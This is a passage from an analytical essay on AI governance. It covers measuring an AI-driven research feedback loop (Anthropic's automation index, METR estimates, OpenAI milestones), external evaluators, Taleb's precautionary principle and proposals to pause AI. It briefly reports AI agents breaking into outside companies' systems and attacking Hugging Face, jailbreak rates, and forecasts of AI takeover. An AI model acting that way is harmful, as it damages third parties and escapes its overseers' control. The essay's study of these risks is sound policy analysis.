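The first factor, *r*, is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The last factor, *k*, is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. They put it at about 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI calculates this score from dozens of benchmarks.

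The middle factor, *e*, is how much research effort rises when the AI gets better, and there is almost no direct evidence about it. With the other two values fixed, *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. With these figures, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, so the loop has a little over half the strength it would need.

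The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which makes the conclusion safer. But the same paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold a year, for small-scale training, to tenfold. If we use tenfold and change nothing else, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, below the observed 9%. Research effort has also grown faster recently, partly because companies now run so many AI agents, and this pushes the threshold back up. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the ECI score came from a different model.

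So the finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess, but the estimate is close to the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect *e* to keep rising as the models improve. If it does, a loop that is too weak on average over two years could be strong enough to sustain itself by the end of that period.

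A randomised trial would measure *e* much better. A company could give its newest model to some researchers and an older one to others, and compare how much research each group finishes. Cunningham and colleagues include this comparison in a list of data they want from companies, along with how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI agents. They found almost no public data on spending on agents.

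### What the companies measure

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above in August, and none had reached AL5.

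Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. This is a practical way to review so many records, but if the model overrates AI's contribution, the index would rise even if the work hadn't changed.

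The index also doesn't measure speed, so it can rise quickly while the pace of research hardly changes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

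Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a separate threshold for speed, "dramatic acceleration", which the company takes to mean a sustained doubling of the rate of progress. METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, just short of a doubling. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. That would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

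Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold. But METR's range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3, which includes values on both sides of that threshold. METR also noted that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Anthropic's own estimates were lower, at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

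Estimates from staff surveys are much larger. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the two models were less than about five ECI points apart, that doubling alone would exceed the 15% threshold. But METR considered these surveys very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company doesn't necessarily speed up when individuals do.

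OpenAI uses milestones to measure its progress in automating AI research. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Some of the evidence measures how much OpenAI uses its agents. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

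The data on results are more modest. OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. These data don't give a value for *b*, because OpenAI hasn't estimated how much faster its models improve as a result.

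### Who checks the measurements

Each company designs its own measures and decides when it has met them. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting the goal, defining it, taking the measurements and publishing the assessment itself. Anthropic has been in the same position. Tom's Hardware criticised its June report for not separating the effect of the feedback loop from the effects of more computing power, more data and human-led research.

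In May, the outside reviewer METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its argument about the risks from automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. The argument also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it, which is the situation METR described six months later.

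The November study was much deeper, as METR had about 11 weeks of access to staff and internal data, including results for unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

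That concern is fair, and it goes beyond commercial interests, because a measurement that speeds up the loop defeats its purpose. But it means the public has to trust METR, and METR has to keep the goodwill of the companies it studies. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Globaia, a website that summarises the report, adds that before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

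*Embedded evaluators* are supposed to make such access permanent. Anthropic committed itself to having outside evaluators work inside the company in a September essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would come from several organisations and have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

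McCandlish says that METR's November study began well before the commitment and is separate from it, though he calls it a good illustration of why evaluators are a good idea. The most important details will be who chooses the evaluators and whether the company can redact what they write. The evaluators will know more than METR did, but if the company can redact their reports, the public may not. Their announced duties don't include stopping anything.

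### Whether monitoring would work

The feedback loop has measurable signs, which is more than sceptics of prediction would expect. But the signs that change fastest, such as the automation index and the staff surveys, are only loosely connected to the pace of progress, and the more relevant estimates have wide ranges. Nobody has yet directly measured the control variable, *b* (Cunningham's *e*).

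The lead time is just as uncertain. In the simple model, the time left is the time elapsed divided by *g* − 1, so it varies widely across METR's range. If the loop took hold in October 2025 and growth was twice as fast a year later, the time left would be one more year. If growth was 1.3 times as fast, it would be more than three years, and if growth was three times as fast, six months. These aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a constant *b* and no limits. Even so, a government that planned on the middle figure could easily have half the time it expected.

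Measurement takes up part of the lead time. METR took 12 weeks to publish after gaining access, from 12 August to 5 November. Two years into the worked example, capability doubles in less than four months, so an evaluation of that length would last for most of a doubling. Evaluators already working inside the company could probably report much sooner, which may be the best argument for having them there.

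The response could be quick, as OpenAI showed when it stopped training runs right after the July incident. But when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59% in a week, while allocation to other models rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the drop. On those figures, total use fell by only about 2%. The restriction may well have made Astra safer to work on, but it would have done almost nothing to slow research. To slow the loop, someone would have to limit total research computing or decide what the freed chips may be used for.

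Most of the indicators don't require any response. No company has to act when Anthropic's index reaches 50%, or when OpenAI's agents do ten workdays of work for each human workday. OpenAI promises to slow or stop if it finds an unacceptable risk that it can't guard against, but it gives no number that would trigger this. It also wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, which would produce better data but wouldn't give anyone the authority to act on them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

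IFP, an American think tank, proposes to connect the measurements to a response. A careful analysis would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Incentives would then encourage any company that exceeded a threshold to move people and computing power to other work, such as serving customers and building applications. This addresses the substitution problem by specifying where the resources should go. But companies can spend the revenue from customers on chips for more research, so the diversion might slow the loop only for a while.

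Slowing automated research also slows safety research, because the same agents do both. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion that went to AI-driven research. A uniform limit on agents would therefore slow safety work more than other research, at least by this crude measure. Exempting safety research would avoid that, but someone would have to decide which work qualifies and enforce the limit on the rest, since a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful.

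A false alarm is easier to recover from than a late one. After a false alarm, the company has lost some months and can start again, though a rival may have overtaken it. If the alarm comes too late, monitoring provides no backup. The models would already be more capable, and rapid progress would have left less time to build protections against what they could do.

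## Ruin avoidance: the precautionary argument from unknown risks

Capability thresholds and monitoring both depend on a timely warning. People who don't expect one can argue that nobody should take certain risks, even if every test so far has gone well.

Taleb set out this argument in 2014 with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady and two complexity researchers, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. Their paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, is about actions that might severely harm the public as a whole. Under their *precautionary principle*, nobody should take such an action until the people proposing it have shown with near-certainty that it is safe.

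The precautionary argument starts from the claim that some harms spread through a whole system and are irreversible. Its proponents count such harm as infinite because it lasts forever, so no finite gain can outweigh even a small chance of it. Proof that an action leads to ruin comes only with the ruin itself, when it is too late to learn from it. Demanding that proof from the action's opponents would be pointless, so the burden of proof has to fall on its proposers.

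The authors don't want this rule to replace ordinary risk management. Their table separates the two, and these are its main rows:

| Ordinary risk management | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Local harm | Ruin of a whole system |
| Recoverable | Irreversible |
| Weigh costs and benefits | Avoid at all costs |
| Independent causes | Interconnected causes |
| Thin tails | Fat tails |
| Act on evidence | Act before there is evidence |
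| Changes from the bottom up | Designs from the top down |
| Evolved | Human-made |

The last two rows reflect their trust in trial and error. When change comes in small local steps, mistakes stay small and die out, but a mistake in something engineers design as a whole and introduce everywhere can do damage everywhere.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Taleb and his co-authors apply the principle to two technologies and reach opposite conclusions. A reactor accident can be terrible, but most of the harm stays in one region, and scientists have studied such accidents extensively. A government can therefore weigh the costs and benefits of a few reactors in the ordinary way. The number of reactors matters because harm can grow faster than its cause, just as a fall from ten metres is more than ten times as bad as a fall from one metre. If there were enough reactors to make the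 danger global, the principle would apply. (The paper discloses that the main American association of nuclear operators paid Taleb for lecturing in 2011.)

They argue that genetically modified (GM) crops fall under the precautionary principle even in small amounts, because the plants can spread and cross with wild ones, so nobody could recall them. Farmers also grow the same few crops over huge areas, and by 2014 almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans were GM. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to die out where it arose, but a gene moved from a fish into a tomato has not gone through that long process of selection.

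This is probably the weakest part of the paper. When the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed it on his blog, one reader complained that much of the paper's argument concerned possible health effects, and asked what the amount of pesticide in food had to do with ruin. Another objected that it gives no method for deciding which risks are systemic.

The paper had tried to head off objections from biologists by describing what it calls the carpenter fallacy, which is to ask the carpenter who built a roulette wheel, rather than an expert in probability, about the odds. But a reader on Gelman's blog replied that someone who wants to know whether the wheel is fair should ask how it was built. Probability theory can show what follows if a harm spreads worldwide, but whether a gene or an AI system can spread like that is a question for people who study them.

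### Repeated small risks

A small risk of ruin may look acceptable if people take it only once. Taleb and his co-authors answer that the same reasoning will justify taking it again. If each exposure has an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures, 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. It approaches certainty as exposures continue, which is why they say we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

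That conclusion depends on the risk staying the same. Suppose instead that each exposure is half as risky as the one before. The risks then add up to

$$p + \frac{p}{2} + \frac{p}{4} + \dots < 2p$$

so the total chance of ruin stays below 2 in 10,000 however long people continue. In general, independent risks make ruin certain in the long run only if their sum grows without limit. The table shows how much the pattern matters if the first exposure has a risk of 1 in 10,000.

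| Risk of each exposure | Chance of ruin after 10 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous one | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Always the same | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| Double the previous one | 10% | Certain | Certain |

Ruin that is certain eventually can still be irrelevant in practice. If the first exposure carries a 0.01% risk of ruin, the second half that risk, the third a third of the first risk, and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and ruin is certain to happen at some point. But the chance of ruin within the first million exposures is only 0.14%.

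Nobody has measured the chance that an AI model will cause ruin, so we can only guess how that risk changes from one model to the next. More capable models can do more damage, which raises the risk, while better protections lower it. If each model would be twice as dangerous as the last when neither had protections, the protections would have to become four times as effective with each model for the risk to halve.

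On one measure, protections did improve that fast in 2026, since attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help succeeded about a fifth as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also the more dangerous model, and its successors did worse on some tests of behaviour. Risk could fall steadily from one model to the next, but this record is not good reason to rely on that.

It is also unclear what counts as one exposure. If each new frontier model is an exposure with a risk of 1 in 10,000, fifty models bring a total risk of only 0.5%. If each day of running such models is an exposure at that same risk, the total reaches 63% in about 27 years. The argument from repetition is therefore weak for a short series of releases unless the risk per release is much larger or rising. Someone who thinks a single future model has a 10% chance of causing extinction doesn't need the argument from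 repetition.

The exposures are also not independent, because successive models share methods and developers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models of a certain kind are dangerous, with a 1% risk of ruin each, and a 90% chance that they are harmless. The average risk is 0.1% per model, so the formula gives a 63% chance of ruin after 1,000 models. The correct figure is 10%, because ruin can happen only if the models are dangerous, and building more of them doesn't raise the 10% chance that they are.

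### If ruin is infinitely bad

Treating ruin as an infinite loss rules out accepting any risk of it for the sake of profit or convenience. But when every option carries some chance of ruin, it also gives no reason to choose the safest. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so a policy with a one-in-two chance of extinction has the same expected loss as one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

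One repair is to compare the chances of ruin first and to consider other benefits only when those chances are equal. This gets the easy cases right, but it would require people to give up a cure for cancer if doing so lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

Another response is to treat the loss as finite. A reader on Gelman's blog pointed out that the paper already treats a human life as bounded. If the good in all possible lives adds up to something finite, ruin only prevents further good, and people can weigh it like any other loss. A second reader seemed to think this would change little, because such a large loss would still outweigh everything else.

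If extinction is treated as a finite loss, how much precaution it justifies depends on its probability. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, more than almost any single product could justify. A one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. Counting future generations multiplies both figures by the same factor, perhaps an enormous one, but the first risk remains far larger. Treating the loss as finite therefore still supports strong precaution against credible risks without blocking every product that carries a conceivable one, which I think is the better result.

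The economist Martin Weitzman, thinking mainly of climate change, reached a conclusion similar to Taleb's with a different argument, which he called the *dismal theorem*. With limited data, people can't rule out very extreme outcomes, so the probability distribution they use has a fat tail. If the harm grows fast enough as an outcome approaches total destruction, the expected loss has no upper limit, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

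For example, suppose that each further degree of warming is half as likely as the one before but three times as harmful. Each degree then adds 1.5 times as much expected loss as the last, so the total grows without limit. An economist can avoid this by assuming a worst case, but the result then depends on that assumption. Assuming a maximum of 20 degrees instead of 10 makes the total almost 60 times as large.

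The theorem is a good reason to distrust calculations that leave out the worst cases, but it doesn't determine how much a government should spend or what it should ban. One of Gelman's readers raised this problem about climate change, where avoiding ruin requires costly action and "a lot" is too vague an answer to act on.

### What a clean record can prove

Evidence from the ruinous event itself would come too late, but there may be earlier evidence of the danger. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into outside companies' systems. This did not cause ruin, and developers could learn from it. The precautionary argument is strongest where no smaller accidents of the same kind would precede ruin.

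The precautionary argument is stronger when it rejects a good record as proof of safety. Taleb and his co-authors compare relying on such a record to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived. The smaller the risk to be excluded, the longer the record must be. Being 95% confident that the risk per exposure is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 independent exposures without ruin, which is more models than any AI developer will have released.

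The paper argues that experiments won't fill the gap either, because controlled tests can't cover all the conditions a complex system will meet. It recommends analysing how a system is connected instead, to find out whether harm could spread through it. If harm could spread, though, it is hard to see what evidence would be enough to show the system is safe, so the burden of proof may in practice amount to a ban.

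Proponents of the precautionary argument also argue that doubts about a risk model call for more caution. Suppose a town has a flood wall five metres high and expects the worst flood to reach three metres. If forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, the chance that water comes over the wall is 2.3%. If the forecasters are less sure and the standard deviation is two metres, the chance is 16%. Read uses this kind of reasoning in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* against people who reject climate policy because they distrust climate models. An unreliable model could underestimate the harm as well as overestimate it, and underestimating it matters more.

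This argument works only if people expect to be safe. If the town expected a six-metre flood, raising the standard deviation from one metre to two would lower the chance of flooding from 84% to 69%. Similarly, an optimist about AI who becomes less certain should become more cautious, but greater uncertainty should make someone convinced of doom a little more hopeful.

### The risks of refusing

People who refuse a technology also lose any protection it could have given them. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted by one of Gelman's readers, calls the precautionary principle an example of *omission bias*, the habit of judging harm from action more severely than harm from inaction. Gelman is wary of arguments about the burden of proof because they resemble a one-sided bet, in which people count only one side's possible losses. But he agrees with Taleb that a danger that could strike everyone at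 once should be treated differently from car crashes, which kill people separately.

If the mere possibility of ruin is enough to rule out an action, the precautionary principle forbids both growing GM crops and refusing them. In the comments, one reader imagined that the crops might start a chain of events that killed off the world's bees, and another answered that they might just as well save the bees from an extinction already on its way, though neither story had any evidence behind it.

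The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection in general form. He argues that there are risks on all sides, so a strict precautionary principle rules out every choice, including regulation. He thinks people miss this partly because they wrongly believe that nature is benign. The 2014 paper replies that nature has a good record even if it isn't benign, since life has survived an enormous number of small variations over billions of years. Sunstein does accept a special principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, which brings him closer to Taleb.

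Read accepts that precaution applies to inaction too, but he thinks people usually pose the choice too narrowly. For example, someone who rejects GM crops doesn't have to choose heavy pesticide use, because there are other ways to farm. He advises looking for an option that avoids one catastrophe without creating another as grave. That is sensible where such an option exists, but it isn't an answer to someone who says there is none.

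Some people see delaying AI as an existential risk. According to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach is more afraid that humanity won't build AI than that it will. He mentions climate change, supervolcanoes and our own failure to act in the interest of our survival.

Natural disasters are a poor reason to hurry AI development. There have been five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years, about one every 100 million years. At that rate, the chance of one in the next 50 years is 1 in 2 million. If natural extinction were the only danger in waiting, a 50-year delay would be worth it even if it lowered the risk from AI by only 1 in 10,000.

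Dangers that people create, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, could be much larger, and AI might reduce them or make them worse. If delay carries a comparable risk of ruin, the burden of proof can't settle whether to delay, because each side can demand that the other prove its choice safe. A government would have to estimate and compare the two risks, which is the kind of calculation the principle was meant to avoid.

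### Which threats have to be taken seriously

If a suspected risk is enough to stop an action, the principle needs a rule for whose suspicions count. One of Gelman's readers recalled that people went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

Taleb and his co-authors dismiss the similar objection that we would have to act as if the Loch Ness monster existed. They reply that even a real monster could only harm people near Loch Ness, so there would be no risk of ruin. This reply doesn't cover imaginary dangers on a global scale. Read addresses those with the example of a Giant Pumpkin that wreaks revenge on the Earth. Following Wittgenstein, he argues that a doubt needs grounds and that there are none for the pumpkin. He says that no formula separates mad threats from credible ones,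 and that people have to use judgement.

This is enough for the pumpkin, but serious disputes are about threats that some informed people find credible and others don't. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) criticised the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi for calling it purely speculative that machines will soon build machines smarter than people. She argued that nobody can specify the operations this would take. Häggström replies by citing Taleb's remark that anyone who could predict the invention of the wheel would already know how to build one. By her standard, nobody could reasonably expect any invention before it existed. Hattiangadi may still be right that forecasts for 2030 have little basis, but a threat can be credible even if nobody can predict when it will arrive.

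The philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This rule doesn't divide threats into mad and credible. We already set standards of proof according to which kind of error is worse. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack so that they don't miss a real one, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

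Price applied the rule to the journal *Nature*, which in 2023 had dismissed talk of extinction from AI as fearmongering. He argues that leading AI researchers disagree about the danger, and that those who want to set it aside need much stronger evidence than those who want to look into it. He doesn't claim to know that the danger is real.

He suggests using the accident rate of commercial flying as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, this is around one accident in 10 million flights. The figure is hard to apply to AI because the total risk it allows depends on the unit. A risk of one in 10 million per model would be tiny, but the same risk per day adds up to about 1 in 275 over a century.

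If the acceptable risk fell strictly in proportion to the number of lives at stake, it would also be far lower than Price's figure. Extinction would kill 40 million times as many people as a crash with 200 deaths, so the acceptable risk would be 1 in 400 trillion, and no developer could demonstrate a risk that low. Price's rule works better as a guide to which dangers deserve study than as a condition for permission. Used as a guide, it demands much less than the precautionary principle, so it is easier to defend.

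### Whether AI meets the criteria

AI as a whole doesn't fit either column of the 2014 table. A program that reads X-rays in one hospital can do serious harm, but the harm is local and the hospital can switch the program off. By the paper's reasoning about a few nuclear reactors, ordinary risk management is enough for such a program.

The most capable general models are more like GM crops. Thousands of organisations may use copies of one model, all with the same flaws, much as farmers in many places plant the same crop. If someone steals or publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The July break-ins also showed that damage can spread beyond a developer's test environment. None of this shows that ruin is likely, but the precautionary argument depends only on whether harm could become global and irreversible.

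Developers might reply that they release models step by step and learn from each one. Taleb and his co-authors approve of that approach in engineering, and cite Wikipedia and iPhone apps as systems that grew through small changes tested under real conditions. But they also require that mistakes stay local. A model that millions of people start using in the same week does not meet that requirement, even if it is only slightly better than the last one.

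If the principle did apply, it would demand more than existing safety policies do. OpenAI released Astra after judging its safeguards sufficient for a model at the Critical level. Under the precautionary principle, a plausible suspicion that such a model could cause ruin would be enough to require OpenAI to show with near-certainty that it couldn't. Companies often can't rule out much smaller dangers, so they would be unlikely to manage this.

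The principle also favours some remedies over others. The paper recommends removing the source of a danger or putting up barriers that keep failures local. It warns against adding new interventions, because these have side effects of their own. This supports pausing AI development and making society more resilient, but counts against building more powerful AI to defend against AI.

### What Taleb and his co-authors have said about AI

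*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on fast.ai, also calls for regulators to apply the precautionary principle to AI, though it argues that extreme future risks should not dominate the debate.

Taleb and his four co-authors do not appear to have applied the precautionary principle to AI. Their 2014 paper doesn't mention AI, and their related statements, listed on a page about the principle by Bar-Yam's research institute, NECSI, are about GM crops and climate models.

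Taleb's public remarks about AI in 2026 concerned investments. *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility* (Kniazhevich, 2026) reports a February interview in which Taleb said that someone would make a lot of money from AI, though not necessarily today's leading companies. He expected some software firms to go bankrupt and thought investors were giving too little attention to the risk of a large fall in share prices. (He advises Universa, a fund that profits from market crashes.) In October he told Bloomberg Television that the pioneers of a new technology rarely profit from it, according to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026). A crash in AI shares would hurt investors but be recoverable, so these warnings don't show whether he thinks AI could cause ruin.

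In his essay on the climate, written in 2015 or later, Read said he was "less bothered" than some by the idea of AI wiping out humanity. He thought strong AI was probably still very far off, because real intelligence would need a body and years of learning, much as an infant does. He also expected climate collapse or a deliberate move to a simpler economy to come first and make such machines impossible.

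Read's reasons for setting AI aside fit badly with his own principle. He tells climate sceptics not to stake the future on a forecast, but his reasons are themselves two forecasts. He does add that he wouldn't gamble too much on them. By 2026, models without bodies could find unknown flaws in well-defended software. Read might not call that intelligence, but a machine can do irreversible harm without being intelligent in his sense.

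## What proposals to pause or halt AI development assume about the future

A *pause* in AI development is a deliberate stop or slowdown that lasts for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Under the precautionary principle, people can demand a stop without forecasting what would happen otherwise, but most people who have publicly called for a pause do make forecasts. Among them, they make at least four different forecasts, which helps explain why some want a pause of six months and others want decades.

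### Four forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claims to know the outcome. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the same claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

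Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to make an AI smarter than humans care about people, and that one that doesn't care would use our atoms for something else. He expects humanity would lose the resulting fight, and compares it to a ten-year-old playing a top chess program, where we can predict the winner without predicting any of the moves.

This forecast doesn't fit any of the three framings well. Yudkowsky is confident about the outcome but not about the date, and he thinks a laboratory could "cross critical lines without noticing". He therefore expects no usable warning, as in the black-swan view, but the event itself would not surprise him. He also assumes that the first failure would be final, so nobody could learn from it as engineers usually do.

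The step from "nobody knows how" to near-certain death is the most disputed one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the risk depends on how developers build and test AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

Other people call for a pause because they don't know what will happen. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 27,000 signatures by May 2023, objects to AI systems that nobody, "not even their creators", can understand, predict or reliably control. This is the black-swan framing, because the letter asks whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" without forecasting a particular disaster.

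The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute published in October 2025, also relies on ignorance. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably. The statement had over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

A third group extrapolates. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, begins with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be "capable of taking over the entire internet" and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is the trend framing, because he assumes the same misbehaviour with greater ability. His forecast is easier to check than the others because he gives a date. If no swarm has that ability by September 2027, he was wrong about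 the speed.

The last forecast concerns the feedback loop in AI research. In the same essay, Amodei writes that this loop, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter warns that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI" research, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This is the dragon-king view, because the danger comes from an amplifying mechanism that used to be weak.

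People with different forecasts can support the same proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two AI company employees who endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

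### What each proposal would stop

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by the American legislators Sanders and Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The campaign group PauseAI also wants a treaty, which would ban training more powerful general models until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

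In a newer proposal, from October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that factories switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to chips that can only run existing ones. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, who also reanalysed METR's time horizons. They call the proposal a "hardwired" pause.

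In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the law to slow AI companies down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that one measure is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may be used to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt.

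| Proposal | What it restricts | Trigger | Length | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None, starts at once | At least six months | None beyond the minimum time |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs, worldwide | None | Indefinite, perhaps 30 years or more | People know how to survive building it |
| PauseAI | Training of more powerful general models | None | Indefinite | Safety and democratic control |
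| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | None | Indefinite | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above a compute limit, and some research | Treaty enters into force | Open-ended | Superintelligence is no longer "premature" |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Nothing yet, asks for tools to slow automated AI research | A later decision | Not stated | Not stated |
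| Amodei, September 2026 | The pace of progress, but not training itself | The research loop and the July incident | Even a year or two would help | Safeguards have time to keep up |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Advanced AI development, and superintelligence | The bill becomes law | Temporary for the first, permanent for the second | The agency and its rules exist |
| "Hardwired" pause, October 2026 | Production of chips that can train frontier models | None stated | About ten years | The time runs out |
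| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a much more capable new model in AI research | Each such model | 60 to 90 days | The time runs out, unless an agency extends it |

Half of these proposals name no trigger, mostly because their supporters think the time to act has already come. An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, uses test results as the trigger. Whenever a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some research, and other developers would hear about it and pause as well. This is an if-then commitment for a whole industry, so it depends on the trend framing and on the quality of the tests. Amodei's November plan to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety depends on the same two things. He prefers this to limits on computing power, though he proposes no values for the thresholds.

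### Whether compute predicts danger

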